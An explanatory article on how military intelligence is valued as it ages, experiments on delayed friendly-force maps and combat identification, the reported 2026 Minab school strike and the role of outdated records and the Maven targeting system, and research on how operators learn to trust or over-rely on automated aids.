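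The researchers based their rules on two surveys of analysts. The first was a grid of the five source grades, A to E, against the five content grades, 1 to 5. For each of the 25 combinations, the analysts rated from 1 to 9 how applicable such a report would be to military missions in general. Three intelligence analysts took part in the pilot session, and the researchers averaged their answers. The researchers left out F and 6, the grades for a source or a report that nobody can judge, so the system has no rule for those grades.

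In the second survey, the analysts rated the value of information from 0 to 10 for each combination of applicability and age, with reports classed as recent, somewhat recent or old. They gave separate ratings for tactical missions, where decisions take minutes to hours, strategic missions, which can take months or longer, and operational missions, which fall in between. The survey used the pace of the mission to represent its whole context.

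Splitting the problem into two steps requires 106 ratings across the two surveys, whereas a single table covering every combination of source, content, age and pace would need 225. But the second step uses only the applicability score, so two reports with the same score lose value with age in exactly the same way, even if one had a good source and surprising content and the other had a poor source and unsurprising content.

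#### From inputs to output

The program combines the ratings using fuzzy logic, which lets a report belong partly to two neighbouring categories. On the age scale, 1 is recent, 2 is somewhat recent and 3 is old. A report at 1.5 is half recent and half somewhat recent. The program applies the rules for both categories and averages the results, so a report doesn't suddenly lose value when it crosses a boundary.

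Take a report from a completely reliable source with content that is possibly true, an A3. One of the rules that Hanratty and colleagues print gives this combination an applicability of 7, or "highly applicable". Now suppose the mission is tactical and the report's age is 1.5. For the second step, say the analysts gave a report with an applicability of 7 a value of 8 when recent and 6 when somewhat recent (these two numbers are made up for the example). The output is then:

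Value = 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 7

If the table gave an old report a value of 3, the same A3 report would drop to 3 once it was fully old. For a strategic mission, the program would use a different table, in which the drop could be much smaller.

The system lowers the score of an A3 report as it ages, which the two-character grade cannot do. But it has no input for what the report is about. If reports of a vehicle's position and a building's use have the same grades and are both a day old, the program cannot distinguish them, although probably only the vehicle report has expired. The researchers deliberately left each analyst to decide what counts as "recent", so an analyst could call the vehicle report old and the building report recent. But the analyst would then have made the hardest part of the judgement before the program starts.

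#### How the researchers tested it

Analysts who saw the system's output said it was what they would expect. This is weak evidence, because the rules came from analysts. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that there was no existing system to compare it with, and that formal validation still needed a comprehensive experiment. *Determining the perceived value of information when combining supporting and conflicting data* (Hanratty, Heilman and colleagues, 2017) later compared experts' judgements with the model's output. Agreement would show that the model imitates experts well, but not that their way of discounting old reports leads to good decisions.

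The analysts did not fully agree with one another either. *Utilizing Type-2 Fuzzy Sets as an Alternative Approach for Valuing Military Information* (Hanratty and Hammell, 2019) reports that different experts might answer the same survey item with a 1, a 3 and a 5. Hanratty and Hammell tried to allow for this by blurring the category boundaries by 12.5%. This changed the final value by only 0.1 to 0.4 points in nine test cases, so the choice of experts probably matters far more than the choice of fuzzy logic.

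*Discerning the Role Context Plays* describes a larger study, in which 77 soldiers at Fort Lewis imagined that they were on a stability operation in southern Iraq and scored the value of four short reports. Each soldier saw only one reliability rating for the source. When the source was "fairly reliable", a report of a planned roadside bomb scored 8.33 on average, just below the level for mentioning it at the daily briefing. A report of fighting on the Syrian border, outside the unit's area, scored 4.8. When nobody could judge the source's reliability, the bomb report still scored 8.00.

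The bomb report was dated the night before, and a patrol had declared the road clear that morning. The soldiers were probably right to give weight to the older report, because the patrol had established only that there was no bomb yet, while the report was a warning that the enemy was expected to plant one. A newer report replaces an older one only if both address the same question. The study did not vary the age of the reports, however, so it does not show how much less weight soldiers give a report as it gets older.

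In *Quality of Information Approach to Improving Source Selection in Tactical Networks*, Chan, Marcus and colleagues score sources partly on measurements of the network, such as its data rate, and treat those measurements as less certain as they get older. Their method shows the score along with how far to trust it. An operator can then tell whether a source is poor or whether nobody has checked it lately, which a single value would not show.

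### When the map of friendly forces is late

Experiments on combat identification come closer to showing how people handle old information. Combat identification means deciding whether a detected person, vehicle or aircraft is friendly, hostile or neutral. Many forces use blue-force tracking, in which friendly units transmit their positions and a network puts them on everyone's map after a delay. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, troops saw their own position update within 10 to 15 seconds, but the positions of other friendly forces took several minutes to update. A vehicle driving at 40 km/h travels 2 km in three minutes.

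Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, tested the effect of a much shorter delay. They recruited 24 volunteers from a Canadian defence laboratory and local universities to guard a checkpoint in a modified computer game. Figures walked into view one at a time, and the volunteers had to shoot enemies and spare friends. The volunteers could tell them apart by weapon, uniform, way of walking and whether the figure was aiming a rifle. They could also call up a handheld map that marked friendly soldiers with blue dots.

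Each volunteer played four rounds. The map was up to date in the first and last rounds and ten seconds late in the second and third. Nobody told the volunteers about the delay in the second round, but they knew about it in the third.

The volunteers hit more than 90% of the enemies in every round, but they shot significantly more friends in both of the delayed rounds. Telling them about the delay made no detectable difference (p = 0.82). When the map was up to date again in the last round, they shot about as few friends as in the first, so fatigue does not explain the errors.

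A ten-second delay was enough to make the map dangerous. In an earlier experiment with 24 other volunteers, the same map without a delay had reduced the shooting of friends compared with having no map.

The volunteers evidently did not allow for the delay well enough. A friendly soldier walks about 14 metres in ten seconds, so when the soldier comes into view, the map shows a dot somewhere else and nothing where the soldier is standing. The map would look the same if the figure were an enemy. To correct for this, the volunteer must work out where the figure was ten seconds ago and look for a dot there, or else wait. The instructions discouraged waiting, because they said that the enemy was about to attack an orphanage and that the volunteers must stop every enemy as quickly as possible.

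In this experiment, the warned round always followed the unwarned one, so the volunteers may have carried over habits from it. Bryant and Smith analysed only 23 people, too few to rule out a small benefit from the warning. Their game was a crude simulation, and most of the volunteers were probably not soldiers. But if people with a single figure in view could not use a plain warning about a fixed delay, a crew with ten tracks and a varying delay will probably find it harder.

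More reassuringly, Ho, Tombu and colleagues (2019) later found in *Blue force tracking for dismounted soldiers* that inaccurate friendly positions did not harm performance. They had 36 participants lead a simulated infantry section to find and support another friendly force under attack. Some participants had accurate friendly positions, others had inaccurate ones and the rest had none. Tracking helped them engage the enemy faster.

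The two studies are compatible because their tasks need different precision. A rough position is enough for a leader looking for a whole unit, but not for someone deciding whether to shoot one person. Ho and colleagues also studied inaccuracy in general, whereas a delay causes a particular kind of error, always placing a moving soldier behind their true position.

A rifle-mounted identification device, which Bryant and Smith also tested, avoids the problem of outdated information by sending a signal to the target and waiting for a coded reply. But if no reply comes, the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken device. AFCEA, an association for military communications, published a caution that the tracking system in Iraq was not a true means of telling friend from foe because it did not share data in real time. The map is best used to learn where friends are likely to be,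 with a direct query to inform the decision to fire.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The clearest recent case of old information having terrible consequences is the American strike on a girls' school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. The targeting database reportedly still gave the school's site an old designation that made it a military target. An analyst had reportedly entered a correction, but in a tool that was not linked to that database.

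If this account is right, the military had the correct information, but it never reached the people choosing targets. The correction had a time of observation and a time of reporting, but no time of entry, because nobody entered it in the database they used. A source grade would not have revealed this, and neither would a value-of-information score, unless the program also had access to the analyst's tool.

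Senior commanders may also have bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was outdated, according to PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), an article from Iran's state broadcaster that relays reporting by CNN. Bryant and Smith's volunteers had only seconds to act on their warning, but commanders who plan strikes on buildings can often order new imagery or take the target off the list. If they did bypass the warnings, they had less excuse than the volunteers.

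#### The pace of targeting

Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven, an AI targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

Staff could have spent more than 86 seconds on each target, since many people work in parallel and planners usually prepare part of a target list before a war. Checking 1,000 records for ten minutes each takes about 167 hours of work, which seven people on duty around the clock could finish in a day. Checking each for two hours with fresh imagery would take more than eighty people. So the pace alone would not have prevented a quick look at the date of each record, but it could have ruled out a thorough review of them all.

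#### Human error or overreliance on AI

Accounts differ on how much the software was to blame. Калинин (2026), in *Провал разведки и технологий*, a Ukrainian outlet's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, says that the Pentagon used outdated data, satellite images and Maven. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026).

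Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026).

Palantir could be right about its program and officials right about how people used it, because if the database was wrong, even software that worked perfectly would have passed on the error. The human who made the final decision might not have caught it either, since a person who checks the software's output against the same outdated database will find that they match.

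The charge of overreliance needs more specific evidence, showing that staff skipped checks because the target came through Maven. This would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. If staff would have trusted the same record in a paper folder, the main failure was in record-keeping. Both could be true, since a fast system gives people more records and less time to check each one.

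#### Casualties and official findings

Reports of the number of dead vary, partly because they count different people:

| Who reports it | When | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, for The Intercept | March | At least 175 people |
| PressTV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026) | July | 168 civilians |
| Bloomberg, as relayed by Калинин | September | At least 123 children |
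| Newsweek | November | About 120 children |

The last two figures cover only children, so they may be consistent with the first two.

The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry into the Iran school strike by 26 November 2026, according to Newsweek. Most of what the public knows about the inquiry comes from journalists and their sources. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military investigation had found American forces likely responsible, as Stewart and Ali (2026) recall in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Investigators also interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

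In July, a group of Democratic senators demanded that the administration release the findings within a week. Three days later, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that the investigation had been with a military command for months and that leaders had delayed ordering the standard review of the intelligence behind the strike. That review matters most to the question of age because it could establish when somebody last looked at the site, when the analyst entered the correction and what the staff who approved the target could see. In September, PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) cited officials involved in the internal investigation as saying the American side knew within hours that it was responsible.

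## How trust in an automated aid is learned and turned into reliance

The air-defence operator knows the clerk only by a B3 rating, but has watched the radar's software classify tracks for weeks. Many of its labels turned out to be right, and some did not. How far the operator trusts tonight's "hostile" label depends partly on that record and partly on what they expected of the software beforehand.

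Trust in an aid develops in a loop. The operator begins with an expectation, perhaps from an instructor or from using similar software, and their trust rises or falls as they watch the aid succeed or fail. They rely on the aid if they trust it more than their own judgement. This choice affects what they can learn next. If they switch the aid off, they see no more of its successes, and if they follow it without checking, they may not notice its errors.

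### Trust and self-confidence

In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant, which heats a liquid to kill bacteria. The operators could use manual or automatic control. When a fault made automatic control impossible, they switched to manual. But when a disturbance affected their ability to control the plant by hand, very few switched to automatic, and the rest carried on manually even when this led to a catastrophic failure.

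Trust in the controllers alone cannot explain this, because the disturbance affected manual control. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a thesis on four experiments with such a plant, therefore also examined operators' confidence in their own manual control. In a 1994 paper with the same title, Lee and Moray reported that operators generally used automatic control when their trust was higher than their self-confidence, and manual control when it was lower.

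Two operators who trust an aid equally may use it differently, depending on their self-confidence. Suppose both trust the radar's software at 0.8. A recruit whose self-confidence is 0.6 will follow it, while a veteran whose self-confidence is 0.9 will go by their own reading of the track. If the veteran is right only 75% of the time, they would do better to follow the software. The veteran needs to see their own score, since they already have a fair idea of how good the software is and more information about it won't help much.

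Overconfidence, habit, or being too busy to think about switching may explain why some operators kept manual control while the plant failed.

In experiments with a similar simulated process, Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly reduced operators' trust, even if it had no effect on overall system performance. This reaction is reasonable if a small fault is a warning of larger ones, but an operator who treats every oddity as a warning will stop using some good aids.

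### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a simple formula for how trust (T) changes with experience:

T = a / (a + b)

Each success adds to a, and each failure adds to b. The starting values of a and b represent the operator's initial expectation. This is called the beta model because a and b define a beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1 with mean T.

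Failures usually affect trust more than successes do, so the model can give them more weight. Take an operator who starts with no leaning either way, adds 1 to a for each success and adds 3 to b for each failure:

| Stage | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| After nine successes | 10 | 1 | 0.91 |
| After one failure | 10 | 4 | 0.71 |
| After thirty further successes | 40 | 4 | 0.91 |

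It takes thirty successes to make up for one failure. The failure would lower trust less if the operator had begun with a firmer expectation. An operator who starts with a = 20 and b = 2, perhaps after a long course on the software, also trusts it at 0.91, but one failure lowers this only to 0.80.

If the aid's reliability, r, stays constant, trust eventually settles at a fixed level. With s as the weight of a success and f as the weight of a failure, that level is:

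T = r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

If an operator gives each success a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 3, trust in an aid that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.75, and trust in one that is right 70% of the time settles at 0.44. More experience doesn't correct this, because the operator keeps counting each failure three times. Only someone who weights successes and failures equally will come to trust the 90% aid at 0.90. Operators often have good reason to fear failures, but how serious an error would be should affect whether they act on the aid's advice, not how often they expect it to be right.

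The model also implies that people with long experience of an aid will be slow to notice a change in its accuracy. Suppose the same operator has seen the software classify 100 tracks, 90 of them correctly, so their trust is 0.75. Jamming then reduces its accuracy to 50%. Their trust will take about 60 more tracks to fall to 0.50, because old successes count as much as new ones.

#### How well the beta model fits

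Guo and Yang tested the model on data from an earlier experiment with 39 people. The participants controlled four simulated drones with a joystick while checking the drones' images for threats. They had help with the images from a detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and they rated their trust in it after each of 100 trials.

To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang estimated typical values from the other 38 people, then adjusted them using that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating afterwards. The average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's time-series model and 0.139 for a third model. For most people, failures had more weight than successes.

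The comparison may make the beta model look better than it is. The researchers limited all three models to the detector's record, although the third normally also uses information about when the person intervenes. They also didn't compare the beta model with simply repeating each person's last known rating, which would work well for anyone whose trust had settled.

The model fitted some people much better than others. Most people's trust followed the detector's record and then settled, but some people's kept fluctuating, and four almost always reported very low trust.

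#### When operators stop getting feedback

The beta model assumes that the operator immediately learns whether the aid was right. In practice, they may learn this only if they use it. Suppose the operator whose trust fell to 0.71 after one failure has a self-confidence of 0.75. They will stop using the aid. If they can see its results only when they use it, they will never see the thirty successes that would restore their trust, even if the aid is right 95% of the time. If the failure had come after twenty successes instead of nine, their trust would have fallen only to 0.84. They would have kept using the aid and seen it do well.

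Operators can escape this trap more easily when the aid shows its advice whether or not they follow it. The air-defence operator can ignore the software's label, identify the track another way and still find out whether the label was right.

Some cases are never resolved. *From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability* (Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh, 2026) describes a reliability score that allows for this, meant for headsets that soldiers and rescuers might wear. The score adds a third count, c, for uncertain evidence, and divides a by a + b + c. If other evidence has confirmed nine of a source's reports, contradicted one and left ten unresolved, the source scores 0.45, even though it was right in nine of the ten cases that anyone could check. The score is useful for showing how much good evidence supports a source, but an operator who took it for the source's accuracy would trust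 the source far too little.

### Remembering similar cases

In *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) used ACT-R, a computer model of human memory and decision-making, to simulate an operator who remembers individual cases instead of keeping two totals. Each memory contains the situation, the operator's choice and the result. To judge a new case, the model averages the results of old ones, giving more weight to cases that are recent, frequent or similar to the new one.

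The weight of a memory depends on its activation:

A = log(sum of t^−0.5) + noise

Here t is the time since each occasion when the operator had that experience. In the sum, one from 100 minutes ago counts a tenth as much as one from a minute ago. The program then adjusts for how closely the remembered situation matches the present one.

The researchers applied this to a task where people searched a drone's overhead image for a red circle. Before each search, they chose one of two helpers to show them an arrow towards the target. An automated assistant gave its arrow at once but was right in only 70% of trials. A human "Commander" was always right but took five seconds. People could see how old the assistant's data were, how many sensors had detected the target, or both. The assistant failed whenever the data were more than 24 hours old or came from only one sensor.

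The program chose whichever helper it predicted would lead to a faster search. When the program had only one of the two clues, the assistant would have been wrong in about half the trials where the program chose the Commander. With both clues, that share rose to 81%, so the program's decisions to avoid the assistant were right much more often. The beta model can't separate the trials where the assistant is likely to be wrong from the rest, because it has only one level of trust for all cases.

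People rated the assistant's reliability at 74% to 82% on average, depending on which clues they had, and the program estimated it at about 77% to 80%, both above the true 70%. One likely reason is that neither used the assistant at random. The program tended to avoid the assistant when the clues were bad, so the assistant was right 77% to 82% of the time when the program chose it. An operator who uses an aid mainly when it works well may therefore judge its reliability correctly for those cases but overestimate it for the rest.

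| | Beta model | ACT-R model |
|---|---|---|
| What it keeps | Two running totals | Separate memories of past cases |
| Old experience | Counts as much as new | Fades with time |
| Clues about the present case | No effect | Similar past cases count more |
| Human data it fits | Trust ratings from 39 people over 100 trials | Choices and reliability ratings from 16 people |

Because the models fit different data, these results don't show which is better. Lebiere and colleagues left the memory settings at their standard values, which strengthens the evidence for their model, but they had developed it using the same human data that it matched.

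The order of events matters in Lebiere and colleagues' model but not in the beta model, where nine successes and one failure give 0.71 in any order. Lebiere and colleagues used their program to simulate an attacker who made the assistant fail in about 7% of all trials, on top of its usual failures. With one clue, the program chose the Commander in about 30% of trials without any attack, 40% when the attacks were spread at random, and 49% when the same number of attacks came in the first third of the trials. Attacks in the middle third had about the same effect as random ones.

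A bad start probably has a lasting effect because the program then avoids the assistant and gains fewer memories of it working. This is only a prediction about people. It is also unclear whether the program's trust fell along with its reliance. The paper reports that the program's estimates of the assistant's reliability dropped after the early attacks, but the estimates in its table are 81% to 83%, no lower than without an attack.

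### What an explanation does to trust

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) tested how people react to an aid's errors in a task closer to a soldier's. In three studies, students at Cameron University in Oklahoma viewed slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby Army post, and judged whether each slide showed a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid.

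At first, the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted it, even when it was reliable. Students who knew why the aid might make errors trusted and relied on it more, even when it didn't deserve that trust.

The students' high expectations may partly explain why errors lowered their trust so much. In the beta model, with a = 10, b = 1 and equal weights for success and failure, trust starts at 0.91. Another success raises it by less than 0.01, while a failure lowers it by about 0.08. A large reaction to an error is therefore not always a sign of bias. The students' mistake in these studies was coming to distrust aids that were still reliable.

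An explanation may work by reducing the weight an operator gives each failure. If that weight is 1 instead of 3, a failure after nine successes cuts trust only to 0.83, and ten further successes restore it. This is an improvement if the aid is good. But if an aid is right only 60% of the time and the explanation leads the operator to give each failure a weight of one half, their trust will settle at 0.75, which is too high.

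The most useful explanation would help operators predict which cases the aid will get wrong. If they know that a detector mistakes bushes for soldiers, they can check the slides with bushes and accept the rest. Operators who hear only that no detector is perfect may excuse every error without learning when to check.

### Aids that recognise only friends

Combat identification aids pose a further problem because a "friend" result is much more dependable than an "unknown" one. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of a Canadian defence research project, describes a rifle-mounted device like the one Bryant and Smith tested. The device queries a figure by laser, and a transponder on a friend's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the result is "unknown".

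A "friend" reply is dependable because an enemy would need a captured or copied transponder to send one. An "unknown" result is ambiguous because civilians and friends without a working transponder, like enemies, send no reply.

How likely "unknown" is to mean an enemy depends on who else is in the area. Suppose an aid returns "unknown" for every enemy and for 10% of friends. For 100 contacts, the results would be:

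| Contacts | "Unknown" enemies | "Unknown" friends | Chance that "unknown" means enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 enemies, 50 friends | 50 | 5 | 50 / 55 = 0.91 |
| 10 enemies, 90 friends | 10 | 9 | 10 / 19 = 0.53 |

The aid works equally well in both cases. But soldiers who learned to use it in an exercise with equal numbers on each side would find that "unknown" meant an enemy about nine times in ten. If they still expected that on a patrol among mostly friendly troops, they would be wrong almost half the time. Civilians make "unknown" even less informative because they don't carry transponders. With 50 friends, 25 enemies and 25 civilians, only 25 of the 55 people labelled "unknown" would be enemies, or 45%.

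#### Testing reliance on "unknown"

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), whose work Bryant summarises, studied how people rely on such an aid. They measured reliance using signal detection theory, which distinguishes between sensitivity (how well a person tells enemies from friends) and response bias (how readily they fire). A simple score mixes the two together. The researchers calculated both from the share of enemies and the share of friends that each participant shot.

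For any aid and mix of contacts, there is a best response bias. If a contact labelled "unknown" has a 0.91 probability of being an enemy, the odds are 10 to 1. If both errors are equally bad, the soldier should fire unless what they see favours a friend by more than 10 to 1. At 0.53, the odds are only 10 to 9, so the soldier should go almost entirely by what they see. If the probability is still 0.53 but shooting a friend is five times as bad as sparing an enemy, they should hold fire unless what they see favours an enemy by at least 4.5 to 1. The researchers compared participants' response bias with the best one to tell whether participants relied on the aid too much or too little.

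The participants had difficulty estimating how reliable the aid was. Those who believed it was more reliable tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more tended to rely on it more. Belief and reliance were less strongly related. Bryant concludes that belief affects reliance through trust. This is plausible, since a correlation across two steps is usually weaker than the correlation at each step. If each step had a correlation of 0.6, for example, the correlation between belief and reliance might be only 0.36.

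Participants trusted and relied on the aid appropriately when the researchers told them its true reliability. In Bryant and Smith's experiment with the delayed map, by contrast, a warning about the delay made no detectable difference. The tasks may explain why. Someone who knows how reliable the aid's "unknown" response is can decide once how cautious to be, but using a delayed map means working out where every figure was earlier.

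A second experiment varied how participants activated the aid and the form of its feedback, because simulated aids differed from real prototypes in both. The changes affected participants' trust but generally not their reliance on the aid. Researchers who had used only a questionnaire might have wrongly concluded that the changes would affect whom soldiers shoot.

Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) compared displays that showed the aid's reliability during use, either combined with the identification signal or separate from it. In Bryant's account, people relied on the aid more appropriately with the combined display. Showing reliability as a symbol that dimmed and broke up as reliability fell also improved participants' ability to tell enemies from friends.

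Matching trust more closely to an aid's accuracy doesn't always lead to better decisions, however. In *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), 161 students supervised four simulated drones that labelled vehicles in photographs as enemy or friendly. In some groups, one drone was right only 70% of the time. Students who knew each drone's accuracy and got feedback after each answer matched their trust to that accuracy more closely, but their own answers were only slightly more accurate, possibly because they could look at each photograph for no more than 2.5 seconds. A student who rightly doubted a label might have had little other information to judge by.

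### False alarms and misses

Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, notes that earlier reviews found that automated aids help performance when their reliability is above about 70% and interfere with it when their reliability is lower. This threshold combines results from very different studies, and Monfort questions whether it applies to identifying vehicles on a battlefield. It also can't suit every operator, since an aid that is right 75% of the time could help someone who is right 60% of the time but mislead someone who is right 90% of the time.

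A single figure also hides which kind of error the aid makes. Suppose 20 of 100 tracks are hostile, and two aids are each right about 90 of them:

| Aid | Alarms that are right | Silences that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Ten false alarms, no misses | 20 of 30 (67%) | 70 of 70 (100%) |
| No false alarms, ten misses | 10 of 10 (100%) | 80 of 90 (89%) |

An operator using the first automated aid should check its alarms but can relax when it is silent. An operator using the second should act on every alarm and keep searching when it is silent.

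Dixon and Wickens (2006) found that false alarms made people less willing to act on an alarm, misses made them less at ease when there was no alarm, and the two effects were largely independent. In a later experiment, Dixon and colleagues (2007) found that misses affected only how people responded to silence, but false alarms made people wary of both alarms and silence, even though silence is the most dependable thing about an aid prone to false alarms. The researchers suggested that false alarms had reduced trust in the aid as a whole.

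*Type of automation failure*, a thesis from Georgia Tech, also found that false alarms reduced trust significantly more than misses did. This may be partly because a false alarm makes operators look at something harmless and notice the error, whereas they may never notice a miss unless the hostile track does something later. The thesis also found that people often believe an aid is less reliable than it is. The opposite happened in the drone search, where people could avoid the assistant when its data looked poor.

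People may also respond to how often an alarm sounds without considering how often it is right. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton found that participants paid attention to the alarm rate but not to how the automation behaved. They attributed this to a simple reward system and the lack of an explicit penalty for trusting the automation. An operator who might shoot down a friendly jet has a much stronger reason than these participants had to pay attention to which alarms are false.

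It may help to tell operators which way an aid tends to err. Justin Hollands, one of the researchers on the Canadian combat identification experiments, described later work on automatic target detectors in Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*. Participants who knew about a detector's bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. They also detected targets much better with the detector than without it, whichever way it was biased. But going along with the bias isn't always right, because an operator should usually want more evidence before acting on an alarm from a detector that often raises false ones.

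Designers of air-defence software have reason to prefer false alarms to misses, since a missed bomber can kill the whole battery. But extra alarms help only if operators still respond to them. If operators ignore half the alarms at random, an aid that catches all 20 hostile tracks will lead to 10 responses on average, the same number as an aid that catches only 10 but whose alarms operators always believe.

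## Why operators accept wrong advice from machines

Suppose the track that the software has labelled hostile is really the friendly jet with the dead radio, and the operator fires on it. The operator may not have looked for evidence against the label. They may have heard the colleague say the jet was friendly but decided that the software knew better. Or they may have doubted the label but had no time or authority to stop the launch. Only some of these are failures of trust:

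| What went wrong | Example | Is it a failure of trust? |
|---|---|---|
| Not looking for contrary evidence | The operator has a minute to call the colleague and doesn't | Usually, if a check was possible and worth the time |
| Discounting contrary evidence | The operator hears the colleague but believes the label | Only if the label deserved less belief than the colleague |
| Being unable to act | The operator doubts the label, but the battery fires automatically | Not by the operator, though whoever chose that setting may have overtrusted the software |

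Automation bias covers the top two rows. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the effects of automation bias into errors of commission, when a person follows a wrong output, and errors of omission, when a person does nothing because the machine gave no alert.

An operator can also be right to discount the evidence and still get a bad result. Say the software is right about 95% of tracks and the colleague about 80%, their errors are independent, and friendly and hostile tracks are equally common. When the two disagree, the chance that the software is right is:

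(0.95 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.19 / 0.23 ≈ 0.83

If both kinds of error are equally bad, the operator should side with the software, and will be wrong in 17% of these disagreements.

### Who changes their answer on a machine's advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds, a "team member" then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs.

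The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described it in the instructions as either having undergone "extensive testing and training" or still being tested and trained. Whatever the description, they chose at random whether the advice was right.

People's reliance on the AI depended on their knowledge of AI, their familiarity with it and their experience using it. Those with the least background changed their answers in 20% of rounds with AI advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about it.

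But these rates count all changes made on the AI's advice, whether they corrected a mistake or abandoned a right answer. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five (53%) during practice, when guessing would give 50%. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to take advice from an aid that has supposedly passed extensive tests. The curve is therefore better evidence of who follows AI advice than of who follows it too much.

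They also found that, among people who had done badly in practice, the share of AI-prompted changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% with more background in AI. People who knew more about AI were apparently better at judging when to follow its advice.

### Random advice about drone strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested people who could not check the machine's advice. In two experiments, with 135 students and 423 American adults online, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each. Half carried a symbol for enemies and half a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire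 a missile.

To get participants to take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. The robot told participants that it could be wrong. It agreed with half of their answers and disagreed with the other half, whether or not the answers were correct.

When the robot disagreed, the students changed their answers 58.3% of the time and the online participants 67.3%. In these cases, the students' accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, and the online participants' from 65.0% to 41.3%.

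Some of the answers the students changed were wrong to begin with. If their first answers were as accurate when the robot disagreed as in the rest of the task, about 72 of every 100 were right and 28 wrong. For every 100 disagreements, the students changed 58 answers and finished with 54 right, 18 fewer than before. They must therefore have abandoned about 38 right answers and corrected about 20 wrong ones, or roughly 53% of their right answers and 71% of their wrong ones. They had some sense of when they were wrong, but they would have done much better by ignoring the robot.

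This was overtrust in Okamura and Yamada's sense. The online participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 on a five-point scale and their own 2.85, although the robot was right half the time and they were right 65% of the time. But they had little chance to discover their mistake. A person who is right 70% of the time and a robot that is right 90% of the time should disagree in about four trials out of twelve. This robot disagreed with them in six, and few people would notice the difference without feedback.

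The participants were not careless. The photograph stayed on the screen but the symbol had gone, so they had only a doubtful memory to weigh against the robot's advice. Students who changed their answers had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 beforehand and were no more confident afterwards, while those who kept their answers had started at 66. Participants in both experiments were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", which suggests that people may resist bad advice to kill somewhat more than bad advice to hold fire.

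### What changes with military training

These experiments show that ordinary people often defer to a machine even when they take the decision seriously, but not how often a trained crew would. A crew should be better at the task and know more about its equipment, which would help it resist bad advice. But it may also have watched its software work well for months. Lyell and Coiera's (2016) review of earlier research found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

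In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice, cadets changed to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9% of rounds and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the researchers' adjusted estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

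The cadets were better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the civilians, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for skill and AI background. Military training may explain the gap, although the researchers say they cannot prove that. The civilians also came from nine countries and took the test three years earlier.

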